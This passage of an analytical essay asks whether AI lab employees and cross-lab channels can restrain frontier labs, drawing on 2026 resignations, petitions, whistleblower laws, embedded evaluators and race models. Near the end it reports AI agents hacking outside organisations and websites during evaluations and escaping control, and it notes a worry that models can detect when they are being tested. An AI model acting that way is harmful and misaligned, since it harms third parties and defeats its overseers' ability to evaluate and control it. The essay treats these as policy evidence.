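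Existing career data could provide a quicker but weaker test. If people had been joining Anthropic mainly because they thought it was cautious, its recruiting advantage over OpenAI should have shrunk after February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to halt development, unless OpenAI's reputation fell as well. SignalFire or Zeki could check their monthly records for this change, but they would have to account for the value of each company's shares, which may have changed at the same time.

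## Cases in which employees tried to restrain their lab

Nobody has measured how much AI researchers restrain their employers, so most of the evidence comes from cases in which staff objected publicly. This is a skewed sample. Outsiders don't hear about it when a leader drops a plan because she expects her engineers to refuse it, or when a researcher declines a task and a colleague does it instead. Open conflict also tends to break out after quieter methods have failed. The share of public protests that succeed is therefore a poor measure of how often staff get their way, but individual cases can show what gave them leverage.

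### Project Maven and the return of Sam Altman

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The letter also asked Google to promise never to build technology for warfare. Roughly a dozen employees resigned. That June, Google told staff it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

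Staff pressure seems to have been a major cause of Google's 2018 decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Gizmodo reported at the time that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. But journalists and academics had added to the backlash, and the contract was reportedly worth at least $15 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles.

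Nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to compete for more military work, and Google postponed it. The refusal is public only because Bloomberg reported it. If it caused the delay, the engineers achieved something that a petition signed by thousands might not have, because they were the ones asked to build the feature.

In November 2023, OpenAI employees used their power against the board responsible for overseeing their chief executive. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

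Investors were also pressing for Sam Altman's return, and the board had explained itself poorly, so pressure from employees may not have decided the outcome. The employees' motives are also unclear. Many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who worried about AI risk and had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter calling for his return.

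It is also unclear whether the board was trying to make OpenAI more careful. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Whatever the board's reasons, the case shows that employees with enough power to stop a reckless leader could also use it to protect one. It also supports the earlier inference that staff who favour speed could stop a lab from slowing down.

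OpenAI staff who raised concerns about its Pentagon contracts in 2026 had far less influence than the Google staff whose similar complaint led their company to change course in 2018. The Decoder reports that Altman told OpenAI staff they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Altman may have faced fewer objectors than Google's leaders did, or he may have valued the contracts more than the objectors' goodwill.

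### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He also said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic.

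Sharma did not name a decision he opposed or ask Anthropic to do anything differently. According to Global News, he was proud of his work there and wanted to write and take a degree in poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explained that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. No change at Anthropic is known to have followed. The company abandoned its pledge to halt development that same month, though nothing suggests he could have prevented this by staying.

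Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, urged researchers at every lab to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that "it's happening anyway". His posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces at length in Turkish, also show that he was hopeful about coordination. He thought warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for US labs to agree on a pace. He also thought that avoiding a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

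In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he expected pressure to race would lead labs to skip steps in overseeing their models, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also worried that the models could now detect when researchers were testing them. His complaint was largely a prediction about incentives, with no single decision for him to refuse, which may be why he didn't stay to fight.

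He gave up Anthropic shares by leaving, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he had worked there for only four months, and he still had a stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares.

Many colleagues welcomed what he had done. One Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In posts quoted by TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", and that he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely.

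*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press' request for comment. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on labs to improve their models more slowly. Altman told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had some effect, but other pressures were already building. Researchers at several labs had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack in July to discuss what to do. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Amodei and Altman had also been warning about AI for years. The resignation probably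 affected what people felt able to say more than what they believed.

### From words to delays

Some employees went on to press executives for a pause, according to six people cited by The Irish Times who knew of the efforts. The newspaper also describes why executives might resist: both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, feared falling behind Chinese developers, and worried that an agreement between labs to slow down could break competition law. The legal concern gives leaders a reason, or an excuse, to agree with their staff in principle without pausing.

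The clearest sign of employees affecting a product came from OpenAI. In late September it halted the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The researchers may have persuaded reluctant leaders, or they may have reported a problem that any company would have wanted to fix before release. Either way, OpenAI still employed people who looked for the problem and reported it, which suggests that sorting has not removed all the worried researchers from the lab.

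Two months later, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that some unreleased models would ever be safe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models (*'Stop training new models'*, Business Today). Several feared that their executives had lost touch with the danger and would put profit first (*Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Tom's Hardware).

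OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company doesn't automatically make it safe. This limits what staff achieve by blocking a release, since the lab can still use the model to help build the next one.

On 30 November, six days after Mills's report, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days, on a trial basis, before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. Smaller-scale research would continue, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

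Staff pressure could explain the delay, but Amodei described the delay as preventive, and Anthropic had already told Mills that it had delayed training a model to strengthen security. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before her report, though not necessarily before the complaints she described. Anthropic could also more easily afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. To tell whether the complaints caused the delay, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic would have done without them, which even Amodei may not know.

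### When staying ahead seems altruistic

Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the end of August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026; first dated 26 November, updated 1 December), Zarkesh suggests why worried, well-meaning staff might fail to restrain a lab. If they believe their lab will do more good than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Any precaution that might lose the lab its lead then seems to do moral as well as commercial harm. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case for such a precaution had to be.

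He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also thinks competitive pressure led the company to abandon its pledge to halt development.

The reasoning also gives people a motive to distrust their rivals. If OpenAI is careful, Anthropic's staff have less justification for racing against it, so thinking better of OpenAI makes them less comfortable with their own work. Zarkesh writes that he didn't see how far this had affected his own thinking until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. His account is the closest thing to direct testimony for the link between distrust and racing that the models above describe. It also complicates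 the claim that dissent restrains a lab, because people can be very worried about AI and still want their employer to go faster.

A convenient belief can still be true. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter. Someone who has quit also has a motive to believe that quitting was right. And Anthropic has made some sacrifices, such as delaying the training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, for which Zarkesh gives it credit.

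Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wants his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company, and Amodei and Altman to talk to each other. He complains that Amodei's November essay dismissed an important OpenAI safety disclosure in passing. He thinks Anthropic can hardly expect rivals to follow its example after antagonising them (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026).

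Neither news report includes a reply from Anthropic. Amodei has answered a similar critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of these decisions. In the November essay, Amodei also wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a reason for staying ahead that doesn't depend on distrusting OpenAI. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

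### Whether to join a less careful lab

Many worried researchers must decide whether to join a lab they think is too reckless, in the hope of making it safer. These cases bear on that decision.

The best argument for joining a lab is that it will fill the post anyway. A worried researcher who takes the place of someone who sees little danger adds hardly any capability, but may notice a fault, report it or refuse an order when the other person wouldn't. That influence is greatest where few other employees are worried. If everyone who feared AI had avoided OpenAI, there might have been nobody there to object to GPT-6.1 Astra. Some safety research also requires access to the most advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how Anthropic's founders made a version of this argument when they set out to build such models themselves.

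However, a researcher who joins a lab helps it every day and may never get a chance to restrain it. Even safety work can speed up a release by making a product more reliable. A respected recruit also lends the lab credibility. The commentator Liron Shapira has accused Anthropic of lending credibility to the whole industry, saying that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

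Recruits may also change after they join a lab. Zarkesh says he once described Anthropic's culture as a kind of hive mind, yet failed to see how much he shared its biases. Anthropic is known for caution. A recruit to a less careful lab would be surrounded by colleagues with reasons to think the danger is small, and would come to depend on them for friendship and promotion. As earlier sections noted, the evidence that colleagues change each other's deeper attitudes is mixed, but a recruit who plans to resist should expect some pressure to stop.

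Researchers who refuse a job can also influence the lab they turn down. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* quotes him as writing that, "almost without fail," those companies then take more interest in whatever practice the recruits praised. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that working for Anthropic is the best way to improve a rival, and he doesn't say how many rivals changed their conduct. But if he is right, sorting puts some pressure on an aggressive lab, as long as applicants explain their refusals and the lab wants them badly enough to care.

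One difficulty with the argument for joining is that the harder a recruit is to replace, the more power they have when they threaten to quit, but the more their work may speed up the lab. Joining looks most attractive for jobs in which a person's influence doesn't depend on being hard to replace, such as approving releases or testing for dangerous behaviour. It looks least attractive for someone with a rare talent for making models more capable and no say over how the lab uses them.

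Worried researchers could reduce the risk of being changed by their lab if they decided in advance what would make them leave and told a friend outside the company. Many might not keep to such a plan, especially when leaving is expensive.

### Shares, silence and automation

Dissent can weaken even if nobody leaves. One reason is that refusing an order is riskier for staff whose shares have not yet vested (become theirs to keep).

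Anthropic's rapid growth probably makes this a common problem. Its staff grew from about 1,000 in November 2024 to about 5,300 by the time it filed to go public, according to Sukheja, so at least four-fifths of them had worked there for less than about two years. If their shares vest over four years, as is usual in the technology industry, most still have many unvested shares to lose. But going public should eventually let long-serving staff sell their vested shares, so they could become more willing to try to restrain the company while newer recruits remain cautious.

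Employers have also used shares to discourage criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested shares. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Such terms especially hinder efforts to restrain a lab because they silence former employees, who no longer risk being fired for speaking out.

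Ordinary confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect. In the letter that Engadget describes, 13 current and former AI lab workers complained that these agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. An employee who can't describe a danger to outsiders will struggle to get support from regulators, journalists or researchers elsewhere. Many of the staff quoted in the 2026 press reports spoke anonymously, which lets employees share concerns despite these agreements but makes their claims harder to check.

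AI may be the most serious threat to employees' leverage, because a lab that can automate its researchers' work needs the cooperation of fewer researchers. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Coxon found it strange how little programming he did himself when building frontier models. She also quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

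In September 2026, Anthropic published an index estimating that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is a rough guide at best. It also doesn't show what would happen if a quarter of the researchers refused to work, because the tasks Claude leads may be the easiest to hand over.

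The earlier staffing example illustrates how automation could weaken objectors' ability to stop a project. Suppose a risky project needs 70 people, but only 50 of a lab's 100 researchers are willing to work on it. If AI did 26% of the work, the project would still need about 52 people, so the objectors could stop it. At 29%, the 50 willing researchers could finish it without them. This assumes that AI replaces people in direct proportion to its share of the work, which is probably too simple.

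Automation might instead concentrate leverage in a few people. If AI writes most of the code, the researchers who choose its goals, check its results and allocate computing power become more important, and the lab might be unable to proceed without them. But a smaller group of key people is less likely to include someone who would refuse. If a quarter of researchers would refuse, the chance of at least one refusal falls from 76% with five key people, as in the earlier example, to 44% with two. Leaders also find it easier to pick two people who agree with them than five.

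Automation would also weaken the argument that sorting slows down an aggressive lab by depriving it of talent. A lab that could hand the work of departing researchers to AI would no longer face their objections and would not slow down much. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete hard for researchers, which suggests that people who can build these systems have some bargaining power. They may have more success using it to restrain their employers before AI can do most of their work.

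## Cross-lab channels that could offset sorting

A lab that has lost most of its dissenters can still hear from people elsewhere. Cross-lab channels carry people, evidence or objections from one lab to another. Examples include job changes, joint petitions and outside evaluators who work with several companies. Evidence from a rival might bring two labs' risk estimates closer, but it doesn't add anyone to either lab who could refuse an order. Some channels also work only if the aggressive lab cooperates.

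### Job changes and professional contact

The job market can mix researchers with different beliefs about risk as well as sort them. A worried researcher who joins an aggressive lab brings dissent, knowledge of how another lab tests its models and perhaps a willingness to refuse work they object to. Californian courts won't enforce most non-compete agreements, so researchers there can usually join a rival at once. Employers also can't agree to block such moves. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several other technology companies abandon promises not to recruit each other's staff. British courts do enforce non-competes they find reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some researchers from joining rivals for up to a year.

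Free movement between labs makes it as easy for worried researchers to leave an aggressive lab as to join one. SignalFire found far more people moving to Anthropic from OpenAI and DeepMind than in the other direction. If the more worried researchers are the ones who move, ending non-competes in Britain would probably increase sorting. An aggressive lab can also decline to hire anyone it expects to object.

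People who change jobs often keep their old friends, so a move that increases sorting can still help the labs learn from each other. In the repeated-averaging example, two labs that give 5% of the weight to each other's views take about seven rounds to halve the gap between their estimates. If friendships raise that weight to 10%, halving takes about three rounds. Conferences could have a similar effect, although labs publish less than they used to. A lab can't easily prevent this kind of contact, but staff can't share confidential test results, so they mostly exchange opinions without the evidence behind them. Shaya Zarkesh said he came to see his own biases through hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic, but only after he had left.

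### Petitions across labs

Researchers can also coordinate without changing jobs. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms on military AI that Anthropic had refused. Staff at both companies signed an open letter accusing officials of playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

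Knowing where others stand could change what researchers are willing to do. In the earlier example, 25 worried researchers at an aggressive lab would each refuse a project only if at least 30 others did too, so nobody refused. If they also counted people at other labs who had promised to refuse similar work, six such people would be enough for all 25 to refuse. They might not count these outsiders, though, since researchers at another company can't protect them from dismissal. The February letter also didn't stop OpenAI from working with the Pentagon.

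The July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, drew far more support. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The table compares the petition's signatories with the lab staff who signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Data on the petition signatories' employers comes from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list from launch day, and the figures for the 2025 statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

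| Employer | July 2026 petition | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4 |
| Google | 191 | 5 |
| Meta | 62 | 0 |
| xAI | 8 at most | 0 |

The list gives no total for xAI. The four larger groups account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures, and at least 10 of the remaining 18 came from other companies.

Sorting by risk belief would produce these numbers, with the most signatures at Anthropic and hardly any at xAI. But 267 people signed anonymously, and the companies differ in size and in how they treat staff who speak publicly. Anthropic's 533 signers were about a tenth of its workforce, if it already employed the 5,300 people it reported when it filed to go public.

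Leaders' approval may explain much of the difference between the two columns. Dario Amodei signed the petition, and OpenAI endorsed it in a company statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind signed the 2025 statement. But that statement also asked for much more than the petition did, and the attack on Hugging Face came between the two, so approval isn't the whole explanation. If approval does matter, a petition will reveal least about employees' views at labs whose leaders oppose it.

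The petition did show that staff at rival labs could agree while their employers disagreed. That week, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign an Nvidia-led letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*).

The petition has not yet produced a common rule. Six weeks after it appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the petition, resigned from Anthropic the same day. The White House Accord followed three weeks later and set no speed limit. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed binding limits, but nobody can say how much the petition influenced them.

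### Protection for people who speak out

The 13 current and former lab employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in 2024 also asked AI companies to stop banning risk-related criticism. Six of the 13 didn't give their names, according to The Hill. Since then, legislators have given some of these employees legal protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but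 only if they have reason to believe that their employer has broken a law, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported only that their lab was racing a rival, which is legal.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. It protects current staff, contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. But most researchers at the leading labs work in the United States or Britain, so few are likely to benefit. In May 2025, a group of US senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers throughout the country, including those who report a serious danger when no law has been broken. The bill is not known to have passed.

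An aggressive lab can't opt out of such laws. They make it safer for the remaining dissenters to object, though they don't bring back those who have left. They can also help evidence reach regulators, who may then warn other labs.

SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff may safely report to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear could stop staff from taking a warning to the people best able to assess it.

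### When labs test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results that August. Each relaxed some external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

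A good test result for a rival can matter as much as a bad one, because it reduces distrust. In the earlier example of distrust, a chaser that gave the leader's precautions only half credit forced the leader down to a safety level of 0.4. If test results persuaded the chaser to give 80% credit, the leader could raise it to 0.5. Nobody has measured whether the 2025 exchange changed what either lab's staff thought of the other.

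Either company could have declined to take part. Both had released newer models by the time they published their results. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms. No second exchange is known.

The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced systems. The agreement didn't cover every lab in the race, since xAI was not a member at the time. Confidential sharing could bring the views of several companies' safety leads closer together without informing other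 staff. It would then do little to help employees restrain their labs, because they can't object to a danger they don't know about.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. These evaluators could in principle offset all three effects of sorting by disagreeing with a lab's leaders, sharing evidence outside the lab and giving worried employees someone to talk to.

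Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

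OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with assessors from four organisations. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the assessors can't see the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in the report that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

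A worried engineer would therefore have to identify herself to her employer before she could explain the problem to an Apollo assessor. This approval rule weakens the part of the programme most relevant to sorting, because managers at an aggressive lab are least likely to approve dissenters.

Labs have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position appeared to change within days. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it asks only to redact confidential information.

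Another measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, because the labs fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. But someone who has worked inside two labs can tell whether one is skipping a test that the other considers essential. The ban would make evaluators much less useful as a cross-lab channel, unless evaluators' organisations could compare findings without sharing technical secrets.

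### News that calms a race and news that sharpens it

The main objection to opening up these channels is that information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues reached a result of this kind in their model, where the lab with the highest score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add luck. Lab *i*'s chance of winning is

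exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)],

where *k* is a lab's capability minus its safety level, and *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small lead matters. A lab whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5, and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes Armstrong and colleagues' original one.

If two labs know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*) or 1, whichever is lower, where *e* is enmity. The following table shows the model's results for labs that know each other's capability, with an enmity of 0.9.

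| How much a lead matters | Risk of disaster if labs are level | If one is 0.5 ahead | If one is 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (*m* = 2) | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderately (*m* = 5) | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| Completely (no luck) | 100% | 44% | 0% |

In the lower two rows, learning that the labs are close pushes both to cut safety, while learning that they are far apart reduces that pressure. Which effect is larger on average depends on *m*. In one of Emery and colleagues' simulations, making capabilities public was more dangerous than letting each lab know only its own when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was somewhat lower. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's system can cause harm too, because losers tend to cut more corners and each lab relies partly on the other's precautions.

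Real labs may be in the dangerous part of the table. Amodei has said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is harder to judge how much a small lead matters, but Emery and colleagues suggest that a small lead matters more if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, and less if researchers don't know which methods will work.

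Their result concerns news of progress, and evidence of danger can have a different effect. In the earlier two-lab race, the cautious lab's belief was 0.9, the aggressive lab's was 0.3 and the true figure was 0.6, which made the risk of catastrophe 43%. Evidence that raised only the aggressive lab's belief to 0.45 would lower the risk to 33%, while evidence that raised only the cautious lab's belief to 1 would lower it to 41%. Evidence of danger therefore lowers the risk most if it convinces the aggressive lab's leaders.

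The same information can encourage both caution and racing. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. A regulator could read this as a warning that safety work had less time to catch up, while a rival could read it as a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner and surprised METR's team.

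Anthropic let METR publish the rate of progress but removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing the causes would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. By Emery and colleagues' reasoning, publishing the rate without the method is still somewhat dangerous, because a rival needs only the rate to decide that it is close.

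### OpenAI's loss figures as a basis for limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that labs usually keep secret, in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a fragment of text). OpenAI tracks its logarithm, the pretraining loss, on parts of its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, which means it gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms). Pachocki says OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of 0.76, which means an average probability of about 47%.

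He proposed that labs agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further major capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where OpenAI stands, but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

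This channel carries news of progress, but Pachocki wants to use it to build a common rule. If labs adopted such a limit and could verify it, they would no longer have a reason to hurry past it when a rival was close. Until then, rivals can see from the figures how close they are, but the figures don't restrain anyone. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. The post didn't name another developer that had agreed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

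The measure also has technical problems. Labs train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also reports that figures from other labs aren't available. Training a model to reason step by step can make it much more capable without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all of the progress between them, and it could push labs toward training that improves models without lowering loss.

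### Incidents and required audits

An aggressive lab can hide a bad test result more easily than an attack on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret. METR and Redwood Research then investigated and published their findings.

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident in August. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Also in September, the evaluator Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently say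 who was responsible.

This sequence suggests that one lab's accident can lead others to examine their own systems, although the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. Worried staff can also cite an investigation's findings, which are more persuasive than a general fear. Pachocki's warning in September came after OpenAI's own agents had escaped, and the incident may have affected him more than a rival's arguments would have. But this evidence arrives after something has gone wrong, and a first catastrophe might leave no opportunity to learn.

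Audits required by law could produce evidence earlier, and Illinois's SB 315 is due to require them from 2028. A lab can't refuse these audits as it can refuse a voluntary evaluator, but it can lobby against the law or try to limit what the auditor sees. Axios reports that New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory audit proposals in several states. The Illinois audits were also still at least 13 months away at the end of November 2026. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their earlier rate, they would progress at least as much in that time as they previously did in two years.

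Amodei now wants federal law to require embedded evaluators and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Exame reports that he also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, so he is willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if his rivals must accept it too.

### What happens when people with opposing estimates work together

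Even people who receive the evidence may not change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and it published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly forecasters with strong records. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

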